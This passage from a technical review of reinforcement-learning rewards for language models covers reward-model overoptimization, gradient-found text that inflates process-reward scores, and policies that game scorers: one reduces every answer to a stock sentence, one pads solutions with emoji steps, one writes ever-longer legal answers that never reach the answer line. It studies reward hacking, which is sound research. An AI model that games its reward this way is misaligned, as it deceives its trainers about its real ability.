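These scores had so much influence because correct answers were rare. Only 7% of Molmo 2's well-formatted responses and 17% of Gemma 4's received even partial credit for correctness. A reward for correctness alone would have distinguished between responses in 28% of Molmo 2's groups and 39% of Gemma 4's, while the full rubric did so in 89% and 95%. This added signal is the expected benefit of graded rewards under the partial-progress argument, but here much of it concerned things that had little to do with the answer.

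On new problems graded by a judge from a different model family, Molmo 2's accuracy was 0.057 before training and 0.049 after. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.043, so accuracy may have changed considerably or not at all. When the training reward covered only format and accuracy, Molmo 2's accuracy was 0.085.

Gemma 4's accuracy on new problems, by contrast, rose from 0.047 to 0.178 under the same rubric, although its correctness in the training logs fell by almost half. The logged figures cover only responses in the required format, so part of the fall may come from a change in which responses qualified. For example, if the few well-formatted responses at the start came from easier problems, logged correctness would drop as the model began using the format on harder ones. Flat or falling correctness in a training log therefore doesn't prove that a policy isn't improving on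 the task. Gemma 4's improvement also doesn't show that credit for principles and units helped it, because rewarding only format and accuracy did just as well, at 0.183.

Adding a graded score can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Lilienthal and colleagues rewarded Molmo 2 for where it directed its attention in the image, in addition to rewarding format and accuracy. Average accuracy across three physics tests was 0.107 without the attention reward and 0.115 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. When they added random noise to the attention measurements before scoring them, accuracy fell to between 0.048 and 0.066, below the untrained model's 0.082, because score differences unrelated to quality diluted the correctness reward.

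### Scores that keep the reference answer in view

A graded score has less room to drift from correctness if it uses the reference answer. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose a score of this kind, known as CER. It measures how likely the policy is to give the reference answer when it has reasoned in a way that could have led to the answer it actually gave. For answer a and reference answer a*, the trainer samples M solutions s and computes a weighted average:

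CER(a, a*) = Σ P(a | s) × P(a* | s) ÷ Σ P(a | s)

P(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives answer a after writing solution s. Solutions that make that answer likely count most. The method uses no second model, and the trainer can reuse the solutions it has already sampled for the update.

One training problem used by Xiao and colleagues asks how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The reference answer is 14. The policy answered 14, 13 and 94, which scored 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004 respectively. The answer 13 scores well because the solutions that lead to it also make 14 fairly likely, as they would if the policy had the right method and sometimes miscounted by one. Xiao and colleagues attribute this score to 13 being close to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance.

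In a smaller, invented example, the policy writes a good solution half the time, then gives the correct answer, 14, with probability 0.6 and 13 with probability 0.4. The other half of the time, it writes a bad solution and always answers 94. Both 14 and 13 have a CER of 0.6 because they come only from the good solution, while 94 has a CER of 0. A wrong answer can therefore score above 0 if it came from reasoning that could have led to the correct one.

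The average score in this example is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3, which equals the chance that the policy answers 14. Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected CER always equals the expected exact-match rate. So CER, averaged over everything the policy might write, can't rise while the exact-match rate stays at zero.

In the notation of the earlier decomposition, the mean score equals the accuracy, p, so the average score of wrong answers, m0, must equal p × (1 − m1) ÷ (1 − p), where m1 is the average score of correct answers. With 1% accuracy and an average of 0.5 for correct answers, wrong answers average only 0.005. A learned reward model has no such limit, so it can give wrong answers an average score of 0.79.

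CER can still detect progress before exact match does. A policy with a success rate of 0.08% will usually produce no correct answer in 500 attempts, but after each solution the trainer can measure the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer. This works only if some of the sampled solutions give the reference answer a measurable probability, and if the success rate is exactly zero, every score will be zero too.

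In training, CER's advantage depended on what it replaced. The figures are average accuracies on six tests for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 30.8% before training.

| Training reward | Trained on general questions | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| CER | 48.7% | 47.6% |
| Average of CER and rule-based verifier | 49.0% | 48.2% |

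On mathematics, CER beat exact match by seven points but only equaled the rule-based verifier, whose scores are also binary. Most of the gain over exact match probably came from accepting correct answers in other forms, and little from giving credit to wrong ones. CER has the same benefit on free-form questions. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", exact match rejects "No, quantum physics is not deterministic", while CER gives it a positive score. Combining CER with the rule-based verifier gave the highest average in both columns, by half a point or less.

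### Training on problems the policy never solves

The strongest test of the partial-progress argument is to use a graded reward to train a policy that starts with no correct answers. If better steps lead to solutions, correct answers should eventually appear. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, ran this test. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, and asked it to write out the path from the center to a given end point, but it never found the path.

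All four training methods tested ended with a success rate of zero. Dr. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward was bound to fail, since all its advantages were zero. Another method encouraged varied attempts in the hope that one would succeed. The remaining two used a dense reward, which scored each step by sampling several continuations from before it and several from after it, then taking the difference in their success rates. When no continuation succeeds, both rates are zero, so the reward is zero at every step.

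Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models write the continuations. One solved about 65% of the puzzles and another about 85%, so roughly half or more of the steps now had a nonzero reward. The policy still solved no puzzles, and in both runs its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters. They think this was probably because the stronger models were too different from the policy. A step that helps a stronger model reach a solution can be useless to a policy that can't continue from it.

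Adding easier puzzles helped the policy learn to solve the hard ones, but only when the easier puzzles required the same strategy. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the policy learned to solve the hard puzzles too, with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. When the easier puzzles had two branches of five nodes, it learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list and never to backtrack. In these last two cases, it mastered the easy puzzles and failed every hard one.

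These failures look much more like the result of one missing step than of 20 moderately reliable ones. The policy had no way to search, and it could become very reliable at following a single branch without learning one. The experiments cover one small model and one kind of puzzle. Most runs were limited to 24 hours or 1,000 updates, while the two step-reward methods were allowed about five times as long. The experiments also leave out training on worked examples, which might have taught the search strategy directly.

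*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) reports a case where a graded reward did lead to solutions. The task is to write small programs, in an invented language, that sort robots by the colored patterns on their tapes. Because the language is new, no model can have seen solutions to these problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them in 128 attempts at each, and training it on a right-or-wrong reward produced no improvement.

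Each program has to pass a set of tests, so Sun and colleagues could use a graded reward. They first rewarded the share of tests passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. On a chart, the score would rise while the share of fully correct programs looked flat at zero, and more training on the same reward did not change this.

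Starting from a checkpoint from this stage, they then trained on the strict reward, which credits only solutions that pass every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved nearly all the problems in this family.

The graded reward was necessary here but not sufficient. It made full successes possible, and the strict reward then reinforced them. Even very rare successes can be enough to learn from. Each training step used 768 programs, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce one complete solution about every 13 steps.

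The share of tests passed probably leveled off because tests, like steps, don't fail independently. A program that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct, and improving on it may require a different idea that passes fewer tests at first. Sun and colleagues describe the abrupt rise as the moment the model found the key strategy. The rise alone can't confirm this, because steady improvement would also produce an abrupt rise under the formula q^20. But steady improvement doesn't explain why the graded score stalled.

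On ordinary programming problems, where the starting policy already has some successes, the same kind of partial credit mainly speeds up learning. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares it with a strict reward for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Partial credit was clearly ahead early in training and slightly ahead on pass@1 at the end, but it did worse on pass@k for larger k. The model solved nearly the same training problems under both rewards, with a difference of only 97 tasks. The early lead in the graded score therefore reflected real learning, but it did not predict a much higher final accuracy or a wider range of solved problems.

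In these programming experiments, the graded reward came from running the tests, so the partial credit was accurate. A learned reward model has to estimate that credit from the text. The closest test of such a model is another *rePIRL* experiment, in which Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on mathematics problems it had failed. Accuracy began to rise early and ended higher with the learned process reward, whereas with a right-or-wrong reward it stayed low and hardly moved for a long time. The partial-progress argument predicts this result, which was measured by accuracy rather than by reward score. But failing a problem is a weaker condition than never solving it in 128 attempts. If Wu and colleagues chose the problems by a single attempt each, as in their main evaluations, the set would include many that the model could sometimes solve, and the process reward may only have sped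 up learning from those occasional successes.

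## When training exploits the reward model

The process reward in *rePIRL* may have helped partly because its reward model kept training on the policy's latest failures. Most reward models stay fixed while the policy changes, so over thousands of updates the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates. The score can then rise even if the answers don't improve.

### How optimization finds a scorer's errors

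A policy can exploit a reward model by chance. Suppose a reward model gives most of a policy's answers a score of 0.3 but gives 1.0 to any answer that ends with a certain stock phrase, and one answer in 1,000 ends that way. A sample of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing the phrase, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Best-of-n selection picks an answer with the phrase whenever one appears. With 1,000 samples, it could therefore pick a bad answer more often than not, even if the reward model is accurate on 99.9% of the policy's answers.

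Reinforcement learning can make the phrase common. Trainers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained policy's answers, of the logarithm of new probability ÷ starting probability. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The policy with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

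starting probability × e^(score ÷ β)

In the example, the phrase ends 3% of answers at β = 0.2, 52% at β = 0.1 and 99.9% at β = 0.05.

Training also moves the policy toward text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model must extrapolate to score it. Some scores will be too high and others too low, but training makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer. Even if the errors average to zero over all possible answers, most errors on the answers the policy ends up writing will be overestimates.

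Wahi points out, however, that a serious scoring error can lie close to the starting policy, as the stock phrase does, and that a policy can move far in a direction where the scorer remains accurate.

### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall. Researchers had often noticed it, but human judgments were too expensive to track true quality throughout optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured it systematically by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these choices, optimized a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold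 model's scores for the policy's answers.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, and the starting policy's gold score is set at 0. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. In reinforcement learning, the gold score declines more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions for samples of up to 60,000.

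Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

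As in the flipped-label experiments, independent noise can't explain the decline, so the proxies' errors must have followed some other pattern. But the gold standard was also a learned model, so these curves show disagreement between two reward models, not between a reward model and correctness.

More recent work allows for other curves. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fit a new scaling law to experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and say that performance can "plateau or degrade" beyond a certain amount of optimization. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to quality.

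On problems the policy can't solve, overoptimization doesn't produce a visible peak in accuracy. Accuracy starts at zero and can't fall, so it stays flat, just as it would if the policy were making partial progress.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Scoring errors do far more damage among high-scoring answers than among low-scoring ones. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the formula for the best policy assigns 63% of the probability to answers in the top tenth of scores and only 0.7% to those in the bottom half. The trained policy rarely writes low-scoring answers, so errors in ranking them hardly matter.

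*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this effect. The table uses it to compare an accurate scorer with two faulty ones, one that reverses the ranking within the worse half of all answers and one that reverses it within the better half. Each figure is the chance that an answer from the trained policy is better than a random answer from the starting policy, so it is 0.50 before training. A smaller β means stronger optimization, and all three policies in a row have the same KL divergence.

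| β | Accurate scorer | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The two faulty scorers do about equally well under light optimization. Under strong optimization, reversing the worse half barely hurts performance, while reversing the better half makes performance rise and then fall, as in the 2022 experiments. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this difference, because both scorers rank the same share of pairs correctly.

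The derivation assumes that answers of equal quality get equal scores, which isn't true of a reward model that responds to phrasing. But it explains why a reward model can do well on a benchmark of ordinary answers and still be a poor training signal.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on rubric judges, using GPT-4.1's preferences as the gold standard. Scores from their initial rubrics matched those preferences on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, counting ties as errors. After they refined the rubrics by comparing four pairs of excellent answers, agreement rose to 68.9% for the weak model and 49.2% for the stronger one.

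Refining the rubrics also improved training results. On health questions, a policy trained with the refined rubrics won 31.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, compared with 21.7% for one trained with the initial rubrics. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly, while those trained with rubrics refined on several varied pairs declined much later.

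But accuracy on the best answers can't be the whole explanation, because refining the rubrics with more varied answers raised the win rate to 34.4% even though agreement on the stronger pairs was slightly lower, at 47.9%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which might have favored the method, but scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on a separate health benchmark with criteria from medical experts.

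### Probing process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues began their mathematics experiments with tests that involved no training. They had GPT-4o alter either a problem or its existing solution, then measured the change in score from two process reward models, Qwen and Skywork, each with 7 billion parameters. A good reward model should ignore changes in wording and lower its score sharply when a solution no longer fits the problem. The table gives the average changes in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

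| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, lengthening, shortening or reordering | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the tests of wording but had uneven results on the tests of logic. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models work mainly as detectors of fluent writing. That is too strong for Qwen, which lowered its score by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question changed. A pure fluency detector would not have done so. The conclusion is more reasonable for Skywork, though some of the added assumptions may have been harmless. One published example adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 and leaves the rest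 of the solution unchanged.

The result for unrelated questions is unclear. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliably penalizing the mismatch and Qwen as mostly missing it, but the averages drop more for Qwen.

In a second set of tests, the researchers searched for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They used the reward model's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in the input, so they needed access to the model's parameters. They optimized a 100-token sequence on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, then added the same sequence to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME.

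| Reward model | 2024 solutions: before → after | 2025 solutions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The small Skywork model gave near-perfect scores to wrong solutions that had a certain ending, typically connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus" along with formatting marks. The same ending also worked on new problems. Scores stayed high after small changes to the ending, which suggests that a policy could get high scores with text that only roughly resembled it. The attack was much less effective on the larger Skywork model and failed on Qwen.

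The rules for combining step scores probably contributed to this difference. Skywork's reward is the last step's score, which text at the end of a solution can directly affect. Qwen's reward is the lowest step score, so the researchers had to insert their tokens before the solution, and the flawed step still kept the reward low. But a policy in training can leave out the flawed step.

### Training on process scores alone

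When Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME, the Qwen reward model was the easier one to exploit. Both runs ended with high rewards and accuracy at or near zero, but they failed in different ways.

With Qwen as the reward model, the policy reduced every answer to the stock sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which earned the maximum score. The gradient attack had suggested that this reward model was robust, but that attack could only add text to flawed solutions, while the policy could replace the whole solution.

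With the small Skywork model, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out whether the reasoning had improved or only the style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The starting policy's solutions had an average score of 0.246, the trained policy's had 0.641, and the reworded versions had 0.472. The share of the gain that rewording removed is

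(0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 ÷ 0.395 = 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. The 43% could be too high, because rewording may lower the score of any solution, and they don't report a reworded score for the starting policy. If rewording lowered the starting policy's score by 0.02, the average drop for the larger Skywork model in the earlier tests, style's share would be 38%.

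The 57% also doesn't measure better reasoning. Rewording a long, false derivation leaves it long and false, so any reward the policy gained by writing more steps or more ambitious mathematics would count as content. Some of that reward could be for partial progress, but the rewording test can't separate it from reward for length or ambition alone.

Rewording barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions, but it lowered scores by 0.169 for solutions written by a policy trained on the reward model's scores. The tests used different sizes of the Skywork model, which may account for some of the difference. The rest could arise because the reward model overrates particular phrasing that is rare in ordinary solutions but becomes common with training. A reward model can therefore pass a test of sensitivity to style on ordinary text and still be exploitable through style.

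These runs involve one small policy and only 30 problems, so the policy in the Skywork run may have been occasionally solving the same single problem throughout. The problems were probably also too hard for a model of this size. There was no comparison run trained on correct answers, so the flat accuracy in the Skywork run doesn't show that a better reward would have raised it. The Qwen run is easier to interpret because that one sentence is clearly not progress on a mathematics problem.

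### Rewarding the number of steps

An earlier experiment showed that a policy can exploit step scores even when the reward also includes correctness. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems. (The first author is a different Gao from the one who measured overoptimization.) They added all the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. Solutions kept getting longer, until many steps were a single word or an emoji.

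In one example, the problem is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution starts with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contain nothing specific but score 0.98 and 0.96. It ends with steps such as "ready" and "nothing", which score 0.12 and 0.13. The total reward is 146.42, and since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have well over 100 steps.

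The reward model correctly gave the last steps low scores, but these were still positive, so every extra step raised the total. In the main experiments, a correct answer was worth 5 points, and 25 meaningless steps at 0.2 each would add as much.

The high scores for vague steps probably come from how the researchers labeled the training data. They had a model continue each partial solution eight times, and they labeled the latest step correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. A step like "Understand pattern" rules nothing out, so it is labeled correct whenever that model can solve the problem from there.

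One remedy, called Clip, changes each step score r to

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. If η is 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.7. Good steps no longer add anything, and padding lowers the total. Clip does need a correctness reward alongside it, however, because a policy could also reach the maximum of 0 by writing one unobjectionable sentence.

The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the correctness reward covers it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. Their Delta rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onward add up to 0.8, the second step's score. PPO bases each step's credit on the rewards from that point on, so each step gets credit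 for its own score, and writing more steps afterward can't increase it.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set, a standard collection of competition problems. "Most likely answer" means the model always chose its most probable next token.

| Training reward | Most likely answer | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correctness | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Correctness + outcome reward model | 30.6% | 27.1% |
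| Correctness + sum of step scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The figures for the sum of step scores come from the end of the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. Using the sum of step scores more than canceled the benefit of training on correct answers. Clip and Delta prevented this loss, but using both raised accuracy only about one point above training on correctness alone. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where the combination usually helped a little. The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it estimates what the correctness check already measures.

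Simpler remedies worked less well. In tests on artificially padded solutions, a fixed penalty per step or an adjustment for length could still favor repetition over a proper solution. Standardizing the step scores only delayed the collapse: accuracy was 29.7% after two passes through the data and 12.4% after five.

A method called PURE uses the minimum step score instead of the sum, so the solution that scored 146.42 would get no more than 0.12. But each additional step can lower the minimum, so the rule favors short solutions that make few claims. The one-sentence answers that received full marks from Qwen came from a run that used the minimum and gave no reward for correctness.

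### A helpfulness reward in DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) did not use learned reward models for mathematics, code and logic, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It did use them for general requests, which have no answer key. One of these models scores helpfulness, based only on the final summary of a response. DeepSeek-AI trained it on 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that don't require reasoning, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset to discourage a preference for length.

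A chart from one of DeepSeek-AI's training runs shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. DeepSeek-AI treats this as reward hacking but gives no figures for either change in the text. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps with these rewards might lead to hacking.

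The chart would look the same if the policy had really become more helpful on general requests and worse at programming. In that case, the reward model would have been measuring helpfulness correctly. Human judgments of the general answers could settle this, but the chart doesn't include any. Either way, a helpfulness score from a reward model trained on non-reasoning questions is poor evidence about a policy's ability to reason.

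### Legal answers with no answer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on legal questions, and the policy raised its score by writing more and more until it ran out of room for the answer. The proxy was a handwritten formula, not a learned reward model. It gives the number of legal citations a weight of 1.0, the amount of legal jargon 0.7 and length 0.3, with each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average and limited to 3 in either direction. Sahoo and Shenk logged correctness but did not reward it.

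After training, accuracy on 320 held-out yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0%, which is no better than chance, to 7.2%. The whole loss came from a drop in the share of responses that included the required answer line, from 90.0% to 10.9%. Among responses that included it, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. But only about 35 responses included it after training, and the same measure fell on a smaller test set, so the experiment can't show whether the model's legal reasoning got better or worse.

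The missing answers result at least partly from the length limit. The prompt told the model to put its answer at the end, and the software stopped every response at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many must have been cut off before the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate truncation from a learned tendency to avoid answering, and suggest testing the trained model with a higher limit. The truncation would still be a consequence of the proxy, because it rewarded the policy for writing longer responses.

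The training charts understate the drop in accuracy because they show a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average over the 320 questions works out to about 0.10 before training and 0.04 after. The average changed little while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, because the model stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones.

The researchers had also designed a separate score to warn of this kind of exploitation. It too used citations, jargon and length, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. By the end of training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

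Adding a small reward for correctness might not have been enough. The proxy gives the bare response "Answer: Yes" a score of about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. A short, correct response would therefore need a bonus of more than about 2 points to outscore a long one that never answers. Sahoo and Shenk also recommend two simpler changes: asking for the answer first, and no longer rewarding length beyond what fits within the limit.

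## Rubric scores and stronger judges

Sahoo and Shenk could measure the drop in accuracy because their legal questions had yes-or-no answers. Requests for medical advice or for an explanation of a scientific field have no answer key, so a researcher who doubts a judge's score can only compare it with another judgment, which may also be wrong. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy trained on an AI judge's scores inherits that judge's blind spots and biases.

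### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric replaces the question "How good is this answer?" with a list of yes-or-no questions. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge gives each criterion a verdict g, which is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows:

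score = [Σ w × g (positive weights) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (negative weights)] ÷ Σ |w|

The table applies the formula to an invented rubric for a question about treating a minor burn.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor, and why | +3 | 1 | 3 |
| Warns against using ice | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −4 | 0 | 4 |

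The score is 12 ÷ 14, or 0.86. If the answer says when to see a doctor but not why, a strict judge would reject the second criterion and give 0.64, while a lenient one would still give 0.86. The physics rubric that Lilienthal and colleagues used had a criterion for the correct final answer, but this rubric has no comparable criterion to resolve the disagreement.

A blank answer would score 0.29, because it doesn't recommend butter. Another common formula divides the sum of w × g by the sum of the positive weights only, which gives 0 for the blank answer and 0.80 for the answer in the table. For any single prompt, each score is an increasing linear function of the other, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either. But averages across prompts depend on the formula. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same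 untrained model scored 0.47 with the first formula and 0.21 with the second.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts. They ran each experiment twice, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. For reference, a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics but never supplied rewards.

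On the untrained policy's answers, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were in giving credit that the panel refused. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common.

With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended near 0.36. The policy got better at meeting the rubric, but by far less than one would infer from the training score.

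Mahmoud and colleagues then asked how much of the new credit at each stage was false. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint, and computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
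| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge run in medicine, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that all three panel models marked as unmet. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

This rate reflects more than exploitation. It was already 39% at the first checkpoint, when ordinary judging errors probably accounted for much of it. It can also rise because real progress slows. If false new credits stay at 40 points per interval while genuine ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%. But in the weak-judge runs, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had leveled off, so total false credit must have grown too.

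The HealthBench results agree. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, still well above where it started. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, though their scores give 19%.

### How much better is the panel?

The panel is a better standard than the weak judge, but not clearly better than the strong one. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all of them with pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, using the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, which is about the level of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and 74.5.

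The panel rejects 15–28% of the strong judge's new credits, and some of these rejections may be wrong. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes this less likely, but the models may share mistakes. Each panel member agrees with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria. The contrast between the weak and strong runs is better supported than the remaining error rate in the strong runs.

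### How judges give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, as the lenient judge did in the burn example. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. A judge might accept "cool the burn gently" as a warning against ice. In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

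The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were similar for both judges and hardly changed during training. This differs from the process-reward runs in which one stock sentence came to dominate. The policy seems to have produced more of the near misses that judges already tended to accept. However, GPT-5.4 described each error and was also on the panel that identified the errors, so no outside judge checked the classification.

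### A check that needs no judge

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without:

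gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4. On average the gap is zero or negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy becomes more likely to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

This is a useful target because the untrained policy already writes much better answers when it has the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave those answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 for answers written without the rubric. The quality of the answers written with the rubric also stayed high throughout the weak-judge runs.

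Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise and then flatten will correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Stopping at the peak would have helped only a little, though. In the medical run, the panel's score fell about 2 points after its peak, out of a gain of 13 on a 100-point scale.

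The gap is also measured with the rubric as the standard of a good answer. If the rubric omits an important quality, the gap can close while that quality gets worse.

### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric itself by having the same three judges compare answers with and without it. The answers were to 500 medical prompts and came from the untrained policy and the policy trained with the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

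| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
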